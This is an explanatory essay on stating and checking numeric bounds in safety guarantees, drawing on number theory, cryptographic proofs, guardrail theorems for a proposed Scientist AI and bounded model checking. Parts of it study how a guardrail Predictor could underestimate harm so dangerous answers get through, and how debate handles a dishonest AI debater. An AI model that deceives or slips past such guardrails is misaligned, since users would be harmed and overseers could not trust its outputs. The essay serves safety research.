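# Stating and checking numeric bounds in AI safety guarantees

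## What it means to state a bound rather than claim that one exists

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will stay within some limit, called a bound, under specified conditions. The bound may concern how many steps an agent takes before it stops, how often it queries an outside service, how far someone can alter an image before a classifier changes its answer, or how often a chatbot produces harmful output.

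A guarantee can give its bound as a number or claim only that a bound exists. Both kinds can have a flawless proof, which makes the difference easy to miss. But someone deciding whether to switch the system on needs a number, such as 500 steps, to compare with the most the organisation can tolerate.

### One promise in three forms

Imagine an agent that reconciles a company's accounts. It works in a loop: a language model reads the ledger and picks an action, and an ordinary program carries the action out. One pass through the loop is one step. Each step costs money, and the agent locks the ledger while it runs, so the finance department would like to know that it will stop. The vendor could promise any of these:

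- "It halts after some number of steps."
- "It halts within a number of steps computable from its code."
- "It halts within 500 steps."

The promise of "some number" is an **existence claim**, a claim that a bound exists, with no value and no method for finding one. The promise that mentions the code offers a **computable but unstated bound**, a number that a proof would let someone work out but that nobody has. "Within 500 steps" is a **stated bound**, a number with its unit and the conditions under which it holds.

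A useful method for finding a bound has to produce it before the agent runs. For any agent that halts, we can find the number by running it and counting, but we get the result only after the run is over, which is too late for budgeting, and if the agent doesn't halt we never get one.

The computable bound is better than the existence claim, though perhaps not by much. Calculating it may take months of expert work, and the answer may be 500 or a number with too many digits to print. Until somebody does the calculation, the finance department knows about as much as it did from the existence claim.

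Even the vendor's stated bound is incomplete, because the vendor doesn't specify what one step can include or which ledgers the bound covers. If one step can trigger forty calls to a bank's server, 500 steps may mean 20,000 calls. A promise for ledgers of up to 480 entries is much weaker than a promise for all ledgers, and it may be the only one of the two that is true.

### One bound for every input, or a bound for each

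The question about ledgers turns on two phrases, "for all" and "there exists". Logicians write them ∀ and ∃ and call them quantifiers. Let T(x) be the number of steps that the agent takes on ledger x. Then "it halts after some number of steps" has two readings:

- ∀x ∃N: T(x) ≤ N. For every ledger there is a number N such that the agent halts within N steps.
- ∃N ∀x: T(x) ≤ N. There is a number N such that, for every ledger, the agent halts within N steps.

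The two statements differ only in the order of their symbols. If "for all" comes first, N may depend on the ledger, so a longer ledger may get a larger N. If "there exists" comes first, the same N must work for every ledger.

Suppose the agent takes one step per entry and 20 more to open and close the ledger. Every ledger has finitely many entries, so the agent halts on every ledger, and the reading with a separate bound for each ledger is true. The reading with one bound for all ledgers is false, because for any proposed bound N, a ledger with N entries takes N + 20 steps. A single bound for all inputs implies a bound for each input, but not the reverse.

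The vendor can repair its promise in two ways. It can restrict the inputs, since 500 steps is a correct bound for ledgers of at most 480 entries. Or it can let the bound vary with the size of the ledger, promising at most n + 20 steps for a ledger with n entries. Both versions state the bound, as a number or a formula, instead of claiming only that one exists.

Ordinary English often leaves this order ambiguous. "There is a filter for every attack" can mean that each attack has some filter that stops it, perhaps one that engineers build after seeing the attack. It can also mean that a single filter stops every attack, which is a stronger claim. A buyer who assumes the stronger meaning when the seller has shown only the weaker one gets much less protection than they expect.

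### What a test can refute

The claim "the agent halts within 500 steps" is false if, in even one run, the agent is still working on an eligible ledger when step 501 begins. Anyone with the log file can check this.

Observing a finite run cannot by itself refute the claim that an agent "halts after some number of steps". An agent still running after 501 steps, or after ten million, may stop at the next one. Someone could still refute the claim by reasoning, for example by showing that a deterministic program has returned to exactly the same state as before and must therefore repeat itself forever. But that argument requires knowledge of how the program works, in addition to the log.

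A single run that halts confirms the existence claim for that one ledger. A single run longer than 500 steps would refute the stated bound, but confirming the bound for every ledger requires testing them all or proving it for those left untested.

Computer scientists have had terms for this distinction since 1977, when Leslie Lamport divided the properties of programs into two kinds. A **safety property** requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable step in a finite run, and nothing that follows can undo it. A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens, so a finite run can never show a violation, because the good thing might still happen later. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that every property of a program's runs is a combination of the two. For instance, "the program returns the right answer" combines "it never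 returns a wrong answer" (safety) with "it eventually returns" (liveness).

"Safety" here is a technical term with a narrower meaning than in "AI safety". For example, an agent that wipes the ledger in three steps and then stops still satisfies the requirement to halt within 500 steps.

"The agent halts" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline of 500 steps makes it a safety property, because there is now a definite bad event to look for, a 501st step. The claim with the deadline can be false when the claim without it is true, as when an agent halts after 620 steps. It is also harder to prove. To prove that the agent halts, it is enough to find a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of entries still to reconcile. Proving that it halts within 500 steps also requires working out how large that quantity can be at the start. Many proofs leave this out,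 so they show only that a bound exists.

### A claim can be true and empty

A claim that a bound exists is sometimes worse than untestable, because it is true of every system of its kind, good or bad. This can happen with image classifiers.

A typical classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose the scores are continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the image changes them as little as we like. Take an image that is not on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two labels tie for the highest score. The top label then leads every other label by at least some margin m > 0. By continuity, there is a distance r > 0 such that any change to the image smaller than r moves every score by less than m/2. Such a change reduces the top label's lead by less than m, so the classifier still outputs the same label.

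This proves that every image off the boundary has a positive safe radius. The argument does not depend on training, accuracy or the contents of the image, so it also holds for a classifier with random weights. A buyer therefore learns nothing about robustness from the claim that a safe radius exists.

What matters is the size of r. Suppose that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that the image file stores it in 256 levels. Neighbouring levels are then about 0.004 apart. If r is a billionth, the guarantee is true and covers no image that the file format can store, apart from the original. (Proving a useful value of r takes methods of its own, which come later.)

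The order of the quantifiers matters again here. Each image off the boundary has a positive radius, but in general no single positive radius works for all of them, because images can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A vendor who wants to give one radius for a collection of images has to say which images are in it and how many of them the radius holds for.

A bound can be stated as a number and still be uninformative. A **vacuous bound** is a stated bound that is true whatever the system does, such as a failure probability of at most 1.

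### From Littlewood's proof to a number

Number theory has a famous case in which mathematicians began with a bare existence claim and spent a century putting numbers to it.

π(x) is the number of primes up to x. Gauss found that the logarithmic integral li(x), which is the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x, approximates π(x) very well. It also seemed always to be slightly too high. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion, and li(x) exceeds that count by about 1,700, according to the figures in Andrew Granville and Greg Martin's *Prime Number Races*. Gauss checked up to three million and found no exception. For a long time mathematicians conjectured that there was none.

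In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the difference π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, so π(x) must exceed li(x) for some x. But his proof gave no method for estimating where this happens, as Revers (2025) recounts in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)*. Littlewood also proved that each function repeatedly exceeds the other by more than c·√x·(log log log x)/log x "for some positive constant c". This is a second existence claim, since it gives no value for c.

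Stanley Skewes, Littlewood's student, found the first numeric bound in 1933. He showed that a crossing occurs below a number that *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) writes as e^e^e^79. This is roughly 10^10^10^34, where 10^34 is the exponent of a 10, and the result is the exponent of another 10. Nobody could write the number out in full, because it has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Skewes also had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how far the primes stray from Gauss's estimate. In 1955 he removed the assumption, but the 34 in the bound rose to 964.

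R. S. Lehman made the next advance in 1966 by taking a weighted average of the difference over a narrow interval, with a bell-shaped weight that is positive everywhere. If that average is positive, the difference must be positive somewhere in the interval, so a crossing has occurred by the end of it. Lehman could calculate the average from a list of zeros, with explicit limits on the error. His theorem needs the Riemann hypothesis only up to a finite height, which a computer can check, and includes an extra error term in case the hypothesis fails higher up. Better computers later made it possible to lower the number.

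| Year | Author | A crossing occurs by about | What the result assumes or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Littlewood | no number | nothing |
| 1933 | Skewes | 10^10^10^34 | the Riemann hypothesis |
| 1955 | Skewes | 10^10^10^964 | nothing |
| 1966 | Lehman | 10^1165 | zeros checked up to height 170,000 |
| 1987 | te Riele | 6.7 × 10^370 | zeros checked up to height 450,000 |
| 2000 | Bays and Hudson | 1.4 × 10^316 | zeros checked up to height 10 million |

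Later work has mostly located the same place more precisely. Nobody knows whether it is the first crossing. Granville and Martin see compelling reasons to think it is, while Revers treats the question as open and lists earlier candidates identified by Carter Bays and Richard Hudson, including ones near 10^176 and 10^298. *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) notes that nobody can name a particular x at which the primes are ahead, and this is still true. Mathematicians instead have an interval and a proof that it contains such an x.

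Others searched upward from small numbers. Jan Büthe's *An analytic method for bounding ψ(x)* (2015) rules out any crossing up to 10^19 by computation. The claim that li(x) is always larger than π(x) therefore holds at every whole number from 2 to 10^19, but it is false. Few AI systems will ever face a test that long. The computation does fully support the same claim limited to numbers up to 10^19.

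Skewes's bound of 1933 assumed the Riemann hypothesis, which has now been proved. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Skewes's bound therefore holds unconditionally, though later bounds had long since made it obsolete. Until the proof, quoting the bound honestly meant stating its condition, and the same applies to a bound on an AI system that rests on an unproved assumption.

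### Linnik's bound without numbers

Skewes had to rework Littlewood's argument to get a number from it. Yuri Linnik could have worked out a number from the existing proof of his 1944 theorem, but he didn't.

The numbers that end in 3 (3, 13, 23, 33 and so on) form a sequence that starts at 3 and goes up in steps of 10. Dirichlet proved in the nineteenth century that any sequence that starts at a and goes up in steps of d contains infinitely many primes if a is smaller than d and the two have no common factor. Linnik later proved that the first prime in such a sequence is at most c·d^L, where c and L are positive constants. The same two constants work for every a and d, which is the strong order of the quantifiers. His proof showed that both could be computed, but he gave no value for either.

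Pan Cheng Dong published a value for L thirteen years later, and it was 10,000. For d = 10, this puts the first prime below c times a number with ten thousand zeros. Others eventually brought L below 5. But a value for L alone does not give a stated bound, because using the formula also requires a value for c.

Youness Lamzouri, Xiannan Li and Kannan Soundararajan avoided the loose constant in 2015 by showing that, for d above 3, the first prime is at most (φ(d)·log d)², where φ(d) counts the numbers up to d that share no factor with it. For d = 10, the bound is about 85. The first primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 are 11, 3, 7 and 19, so the bound is correct, somewhat generous, and checkable by hand. Their proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity,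 and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, so the bound no longer depends on that condition either.

### Sound methods and confidence levels

A stated bound is only as good as the method that produced it, and two terms describe what a method can promise.

A method is **sound** if, given its assumptions, it never reports a bound that the system violates. The checking of Alpöge's proof relied on such an assumption. Two of the programs that checked it come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities state this result as holding "relative to set theory", so the assurance would lapse if the axioms of set theory contradicted one another. A sound method can still give useless bounds, such as "failure probability at most 1" for every system.

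Methods that rely on sampling usually cannot guarantee a true bound every time, so they come with a **confidence level**, which is how often the method gives a true bound over repeated sampling. At a 95% confidence level, up to one use of the method in twenty may give a false bound. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that a particular bound, already calculated from one set of tests, is true.

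## Turning a guarantee about limits into a number

Many safety and security theorems hold only "in the limit", "for large enough n" or "for some constant C". Each phrase leaves out a number, so the theorem is only a claim that the number exists or, at best, a bound that can be computed but isn't stated. Anyone who wants to rely on the theorem has to find the number first.

A reviewer can turn a guarantee about limits into a number by listing every quantity the theorem leaves unspecified and asking who could compute each one, and from what information. The reviewer then inserts values that match the system under review and checks whether the result still rules anything out.

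| Phrase in the theorem | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "tends to zero as n grows" | how large n must be to reach a given value |
| "for large enough n" | the n from which the result holds |
| "for some constant C" | C |
| "O(n²)" | the constant in front of n², and the n from which it applies |
| "in polynomial time" | the degree of the polynomial and its coefficients |

Suppose a vendor proves that a classifier trained on n examples has an error rate of at most C/√n for some constant C. The theorem is equally true whether C is 10 or 1,000. If C is 10, ten thousand examples give a bound of 10%, and a million give 1%. If C is 1,000, ten thousand examples give a bound of 1,000%, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%, and getting to 1% would take ten billion examples.

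A limit doesn't depend on any finite part of a sequence. We could replace the first trillion terms with anything and the limit would stay the same. A guarantee about the limit is therefore compatible with any behaviour at the sizes people use.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

Cryptographers have long dealt with this problem. One of their standard definitions is **asymptotic security**. A scheme meets it if every attacker whose running time is at most a polynomial in the key length k has a negligible chance of success. A chance is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such power.

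Suppose anyone can instantly break a cipher if its key length k is less than a million bits, but an attacker breaks it with probability only 2^-k if the key is longer. This cipher is asymptotically secure, but it gives no protection in practice because typical keys have a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

A **concrete security** guarantee states that an attacker with time t and q queries succeeds with probability at most ε. A query is a request the attacker can make to the honest system, such as asking it to sign a message. If blind guessing works half the time, ε measures the improvement over guessing. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives the example of an attacker trying to tell which of two messages was encrypted, who must succeed with probability at least ½ + ε.

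Proofs of both kinds are usually conditional. For instance, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. Cryptographers instead give a **reduction**, a procedure that would turn any successful attacker into a fast way of solving a problem they believe is hard. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists. The conversion loses some speed or success probability, and an asymptotic theorem ignores that loss as long as it is polynomial.

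### A setting that protects against nobody

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator stretches a short random secret into a long string of bits that should look random. The user picks a secret starting number and a modulus N that is the product of two large secret primes. The generator squares the number, divides by N, outputs the last few bits of the remainder, and repeats with the remainder as the new number. A reduction shows that anyone who could tell the output from truly random bits could also factor N.

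Outputting more bits per squaring makes the generator faster but gives attackers more information. The asymptotic theorem permits O(log log N) bits per squaring, but it doesn't specify the constant in front of log log N or how large N must be for the result to hold. Koblitz and Menezes recount that people read the theorem as if the constant were 1 and a 768-bit modulus were large enough. For such a modulus, log₂ N is about 768 and log₂ 768 is about 9.6, so these readers concluded that 9 bits per squaring were secure.

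Koblitz and Menezes (2006), in *Another Look at "Provable Security". II*, put these values into the best concrete versions of the theorem. One version protects the generator only against attackers who run for less than 2^-264 time units, and in another the permitted running time is negative.

2^-264 is about 3 × 10^-80. Even if one time unit were the present age of the universe, the permitted attack would last about 10^-62 seconds, far less time than light takes to cross a proton. Every attacker runs for longer than that, so the theorem does not rule out any attacker. The bound is vacuous and would also hold for a generator that printed its own secret.

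A bound like this is roughly the work needed to factor N divided by the loss in the reduction. At this setting the loss is 2^264 times the work of factoring, so the proof guarantees no useful security, but this doesn't show that the generator itself is weak. (A 768-bit modulus is too short today for a separate reason: researchers factored one in 2009.) With a much longer modulus, the concrete theorems do give useful bounds, but the generator is slower.

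### What a tight proof changes

Cryptographers measure the loss with a ratio called the **tightness gap**. Suppose an attacker breaks the scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction uses that attacker to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is T′ε/(Tε′). If the gap is close to 1, the proof is tight, and breaking the scheme is about as hard as solving the problem.

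*Another Look at Provable Security* (Menezes, 2012) gives an example using a signature scheme built on RSA. It assumes that solving the RSA problem with a 1,024-bit modulus takes at least 2^80 steps. The original proof for the scheme has a tightness gap of q, the number of times the attacker computes the scheme's hash function. Attackers can do this on their own computers, so q might be as large as 2^60. In that case, the proof guarantees only that a forgery takes 2^80/2^60 = 2^20 steps, or about a million, which a laptop can do in moments. Restoring the guarantee to 2^80 steps would require a modulus of at least 4,000 bits, and Menezes adds that no one would take such a recommendation seriously.

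Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a proof in which the gap is the number of signatures that the attacker obtains from the legitimate signer. This number is much smaller, and the signer controls it. If the signer stops at 2^30 signatures, the same assumption gives a guarantee of 2^50 steps, which is about a billion times stronger than the earlier proof gave for the same scheme.

Cryptographers disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether loose proofs matter. Menezes quotes a referee who said reactions to papers by Menezes and his colleagues ranged "from visceral hatred to adulation". Those relaxed about loose proofs can argue that someone may yet find a tighter one, that the scheme may be secure even if no tight proof exists, and that a loose proof is better than none. Standards bodies often act as if they agree. Xavier Boyen compared three encryption schemes partly by how tight their proofs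 were, but an internet standard he co-wrote for two of them doesn't recommend larger parameters to make up for the looseness.

However, a gap may correspond to a real attack. Menezes gives an example involving message authentication codes, tags that two people with a shared secret key attach to their messages to detect forgeries. A security proof for one user extends to n users with a tightness gap of n, and an attack by Eli Biham gains exactly that factor. The attacker collects every user's tag for the same message, then tries keys until one reproduces any of the tags. With 80-bit keys and 2^20 users, this takes about 2^60 attempts, compared with about 2^80 for attacking a single user.

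A simple defence is to include a string unique to each session when computing the tag. The modified scheme resists the attack, but its proof has the same gap of n, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether an attack exists. A loose proof may still be decent evidence that a design makes sense, but anyone who quotes a security level from it has to account for the gap first.

A theorem that gives explicit numbers can still contain a hidden existence claim. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used authentication code HMAC. He concluded that, with the hash function MD5 and messages of up to 2^20 blocks, NMAC was secure up to about 2^44 queries. His reduction relied on a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability, which exists but is infeasible to find.

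Koblitz and Menezes objected that the theorem then needs the stronger assumption that the hash function's core also withstands attackers who are given such unfindable information. Allowing for these attackers lowers the guarantee to at most 2^22 queries, or about four million. Bellare answered that concrete security had always included such attackers. Even if he is right about the convention, a user of NMAC still needs the smaller number.

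### Two constants that nobody can compute

For Blum-Blum-Shub, someone could fill in the numbers and see that the result was worthless. Other theorems depend on quantities that have definite values but that nobody knows how to calculate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains one of these theorems. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, presented it as a "formal safety case" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

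The paper is about the Scientist AI, a proposed system built around a Predictor. The Predictor is a network that estimates how probable a statement is given the evidence, and it should have no goals of its own. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of starting beliefs and the data. A guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the chance of a specified harm by too much.

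The danger is that a Predictor underestimates harm in the specific cases where doing so makes the guardrail let harmful answers through. Under the paper's definition, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering at all. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) These probabilities come from the posterior, so the definition misses any hazard that the posterior does not capture.

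Their main safety theorem, Theorem 5.26, is that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors depend on the loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. The paper divides the range of loss values into bands of equal width, so each band contains Predictors with similar loss.

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialisation, before training starts.
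- **C_bad** limits how much training can enrich a band with dangerous Predictors. At every step, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was at initialisation.

At any step, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell, so each fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of these fractions, so it has the same upper bound.

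### Why a finite constant is not enough

The theorem requires only that some finite C_bad exists, which is a very weak requirement. If there are finitely many bands, as there are when a computer stores the loss as an ordinary finite number, we can set C_bad = 1/r_min, where r_min is the smallest nonzero initial dangerous fraction of any band.

- In a band where r is above zero, C_bad × r is at least 1. No fraction exceeds 1, so the requirement holds whatever training does.
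- In a band where r is zero, the dangerous fraction stays at zero. This follows from a separate assumption in the paper, that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had probability zero at initialisation.

So a finite C_bad always exists. But R_shell is the largest r, which we can call r_max, and this automatic choice of C_bad gives a bound of r_max/r_min. That is never less than 1, so the bound is vacuous. (If r is zero in every band, there is no r_min to use, but then the probability of a dangerous Predictor is zero anyway.)

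If three bands have initial dangerous fractions of 10^-12, 10^-10 and 10^-9, the automatic C_bad is 10^12 and the bound is 1,000. Showing that C_bad is at most 100 would lower the bound to one in ten million. The theorem's content therefore depends entirely on the value of C_bad, and the theorem excludes nothing unless C_bad is below 1/R_shell. With infinitely many bands, the fractions could get arbitrarily close to zero, and a finite C_bad might not exist. Requiring a finite C_bad would then rule something out, but it still wouldn't provide a usable number.

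Bengio and colleagues do have reasons to expect both factors to be small. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. For this to happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

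The paper presents this as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration's result depends almost entirely on that assumption. A single misconception, say that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of Predictors shared it, the dangerous fraction would be at least 1%. An appendix acknowledges a version of this problem, in which dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors line up with directions in which Predictors can vary a lot without changing their loss.

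For C_bad, the argument is that training contains no signal about what happens after deployment, because it rewards a Predictor only for approaching the posterior. Dangerous Predictors could become more common within a band only if danger happened to correlate with something training responds to, such as the size of the gradients (the signals that adjust the network).

The same appendix splits the bound into finer parts. Within a band, the dangerous fraction is at most exp(K + K^μ + log N − dΨ):

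- K measures how well the features that training responds to give away which Predictors are dangerous.
- K^μ allows for an initialisation that happens to favour dangerous Predictors.
- N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm.
- dΨ measures how rare each pattern is, where d is roughly the number of possible questions.

The paper predicts that dΨ will dominate because d is astronomically large, but it gives no value for Ψ. If d is 10^30 and Ψ is 10^-30, dΨ is only 1. The paper also predicts that K will be O(m), where m is the number of independent errors that the harm requires, but it doesn't give the constant in that bound either.

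Bengio and colleagues state that neither R_shell nor C_bad is directly computable in practice, but they propose testing a claim that R_shell is small by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that finds none would not certify it, because a thousand samples will almost certainly miss a fraction of one in a billion. The bands that matter most are also the hardest to sample, because R_shell concerns randomly initialised Predictors, and a random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help.

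Appendix A of the paper gives a simpler fallback result. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the risk of deploying it approaches the risk of deploying the posterior behind the same guardrail. If the guarded posterior stays within A_safe, the trained system does too, in the limit. This version doesn't need C_bad, but it doesn't give the training step at which the risk becomes acceptable, and the Predictor may be dangerous before then. The main theorem covers every step, but its bound depends on two constants that nobody can compute.

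### How much data is enough

Some of the same researchers had earlier proved bounds that lack a different number. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that keeps a list of theories about the world, updates their probabilities as data arrive, and blocks actions that may be too risky. An action's true risk is its risk under the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail relies on a cautious theory, the one for which current probability times predicted risk is largest.

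Suppose first that the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution. The paper proves that there is a number N such that, after N observations, the cautious theory's risk estimate is never below the true risk. With enough data, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable one. From then on, the cautious theory is at most as probable as the true theory, but its probability multiplied by its risk is at least as large as the true theory's, so its risk must be at least as large too.

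The paper gives no value for N and states that it doesn't address the rate of convergence. N also depends on which data arrive, so there may be no single N for all runs. An operator can't tell whether N has passed, because that would require knowing which theory is true, and a false theory that leads today may lose its lead next year.

If we know the theories, we can roughly estimate how many observations it takes for the true theory to become as probable as a rival. Each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's probability to the rival's by a fixed amount on average. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their predictions differ. If the rival starts out 500,000 times as probable, the true theory has a gap of about 13 to close in the natural logarithm. That should take about 1,300 observations if the divergence is 0.01, and about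 13 million if it is a millionth. Chance fluctuations can make it take much longer.

When the data need not be independent, Bengio and colleagues obtain bounds that don't involve an N and that hold at all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. These bounds require p, the probability that the guardrail assigned to the true theory at the outset. The weaker bound divides the estimate by δp. If δ is 1% and p is one in a million, this multiplies the estimate by 10^8, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be far above 1.

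The stronger bound is the highest risk estimate among a set of credible theories, so it can't exceed 1. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all theories ranked at or above it. The guarantee requires α to be less than δp, which is 10^-8 in the same example, so the set may include some very improbable and very pessimistic theories. Still, p is easier to handle than N. A developer can state an assumption about p, such as that the truth is one of a million theories with equal starting probabilities, and others can dispute it.

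In the paper's experiment, p is known. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and the episode ended in an explosion if an action's reward exceeded a threshold. The 1,024 possible theories had equal starting probabilities, so p was 1/1,024. The theorem then guarantees that the stronger bound holds with a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative for any α above about 0.001.

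With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem promised, but mostly because of the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low.

### Convergence with no computable rate

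In some cases no general method can supply the missing number. Ernst Specker showed in 1949 that a sequence that is easy to compute can converge at a rate no program can compute. To build one such sequence, number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let s_n be the sum of 2^-i over every program i, among the first n, that halts within n steps. We can compute any s_n by running each of the first n programs for n steps. The sums never decrease and never exceed 1, so they converge.

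Suppose that a program could compute the rate. Given k, it would return an n, at least as large as k, for which s_n is less than 2^-k below the limit. We could then find out whether program k ever halts by running it for n steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will, because halting later would add 2^-k to the sum, which is already less than 2^-k below its limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every k whether program k halts, so no program can compute the rate.

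Each k still has a correct n, and someone may be able to prove what it is for a particular k, but no single method works for every k.

Long-run averages can behave in the same way. Ergodic theorems guarantee that, in a large class of systems, the average of a measured quantity over time converges to a limit. But Jeremy Avigad, Philipp Gerhardy and Henry Towsner showed that it isn't possible in general to compute how fast such averages converge. So an ergodic theorem applied to a machine's failure rate might guarantee a long-run limit without giving a way to compute how soon the average gets close to it.

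**Proof mining** is the search for numbers in proofs that don't appear to contain any. It grew out of Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s, which used Littlewood's theorem on π(x) and li(x) as an example, and Ulrich Kohlenbach later developed it into a systematic method. A computable rate of convergence gives a point after which a sequence stays within ε of its limit. When no such rate exists, proof mining can often still extract a weaker bound, on what Terence Tao has called **metastability**. This bound gives a point by which the sequence must have begun a stretch, of a length chosen in advance, over which it moves by less than ε.

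Specker-type sums have such a bound even though they have no computable rate. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each stretch is 1,000 steps long, so the first 11,000 steps contain 11 stretches. If the sums rose by 0.1 or more over every stretch, they would rise by at least 1.1, which is impossible because they never exceed 1. At least one stretch is therefore stable to within 0.1, and it begins no later than step 10,000. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner used a harder argument to obtain explicit bounds of this type for ergodic averages.

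A metastability bound is much weaker than a rate of convergence. We don't know in advance which stretch of the sequence will be stable, and the sequence may jump as soon as that stretch ends. A failure rate could hold steady for a month, as the bound guaranteed, and then double. An operator who wants to release a system at the start of a stable period could identify that period only after it ended.

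### What a theorem about limits is good for

Asymptotic guarantees are still worth having, because they let developers test the logic of a design before anyone knows the constants. Developers may be able to find out on paper that a method for supervising AI systems would fail even with unlimited data and computing power. The limit result for the Scientist AI is useful because it separates two requirements: the Predictor must approach the posterior, and a guardrail that uses the posterior itself must be safe enough. If the second requirement isn't met, training the Predictor for longer won't help.

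Koblitz and Menezes criticize security proofs but see similar benefits in them. Writing a proof requires precision. A finished proof rules out some categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others, and an obstacle in the proof may point to a real weakness. They also warn that changing a design to make its proof work can introduce new weaknesses, commonly by making the design more complicated.

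Work on debate has followed this order, with theory first and constants later. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case based on debate and made asymptotic guarantees an early focus. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater with a polynomial amount of computation can win against a dishonest one with exponentially more. This is good evidence that the rules of debate make sense, but to use the result for a particular task, a developer would still need to know which polynomial bounds the honest debater's computation.

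A design that fails in the limit can still be usable. The claim that li(x) exceeds π(x) fails for some large numbers, but it holds for every whole number from 2 to 10^19. A safety method could likewise break down for large enough systems but work for every system anyone builds. To rely on it, its developers would have to prove that it cannot break down below a specific size.

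## Checking a bound on the number of steps

A computer can often prove that a system doesn't fail within a specific number of steps. The usual method is **bounded model checking**, which covers every run up to a chosen length. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced it to look for errors in circuit designs, and engineers now use it on software too. The number of steps that a claim covers is its **horizon**.

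### Turning runs into a formula

An engineer first describes the system in three parts:

- The **states** are all the configurations that the system's memory could be in. A memory of n bits has 2^n of them.
- The **initial states** are those in which the system can start. I(s) means "s is an initial state".
- The **transitions** are the single steps that the system can take. T(s, s′) means "the system can go from s to s′ in one step".

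A three-bit counter, for example, has eight states, 0 to 7. Suppose it starts at 0, adds 1 at each step, and goes from 7 back to 0, and that state 6 is forbidden. Then I(s) is the condition s = 0, and T(s, s′) is the condition s′ = s + 1, except that 7 leads to 0.

To check the first k steps, the checker writes down k copies of T, one for each step. This is called **unrolling**. It then adds the condition that at least one state along the way is bad:

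I(s_0) ∧ T(s_0, s_1) ∧ … ∧ T(s_(k−1), s_k) ∧ (bad(s_0) ∨ … ∨ bad(s_k))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each state is a string of bits, so the formula contains only variables that are true or false. The checker passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. There are two possible answers:

- **Satisfiable.** The values that the solver found describe a run that reaches a bad state, and an engineer can follow it step by step.
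- **Unsatisfiable.** No run reaches a bad state within k steps. This is a proof, but it says nothing about step k + 1.

The solver may also run out of time or memory, which settles nothing.

At k = 5, the counter takes the values 0 through 5. None of these is forbidden, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the check passes. At k = 6, the solver finds a run from 0 to 6, which is forbidden, so the check fails. If the checker raises k by one each time, the first bad run it finds is the shortest.

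When a claim states a bound on the number of steps, the checker doesn't need to look beyond that bound. To test whether an agent halts within 500 steps, the checker unrolls 500 transitions and looks for a run that hasn't halted by the end. If there is none, the claim is proved.

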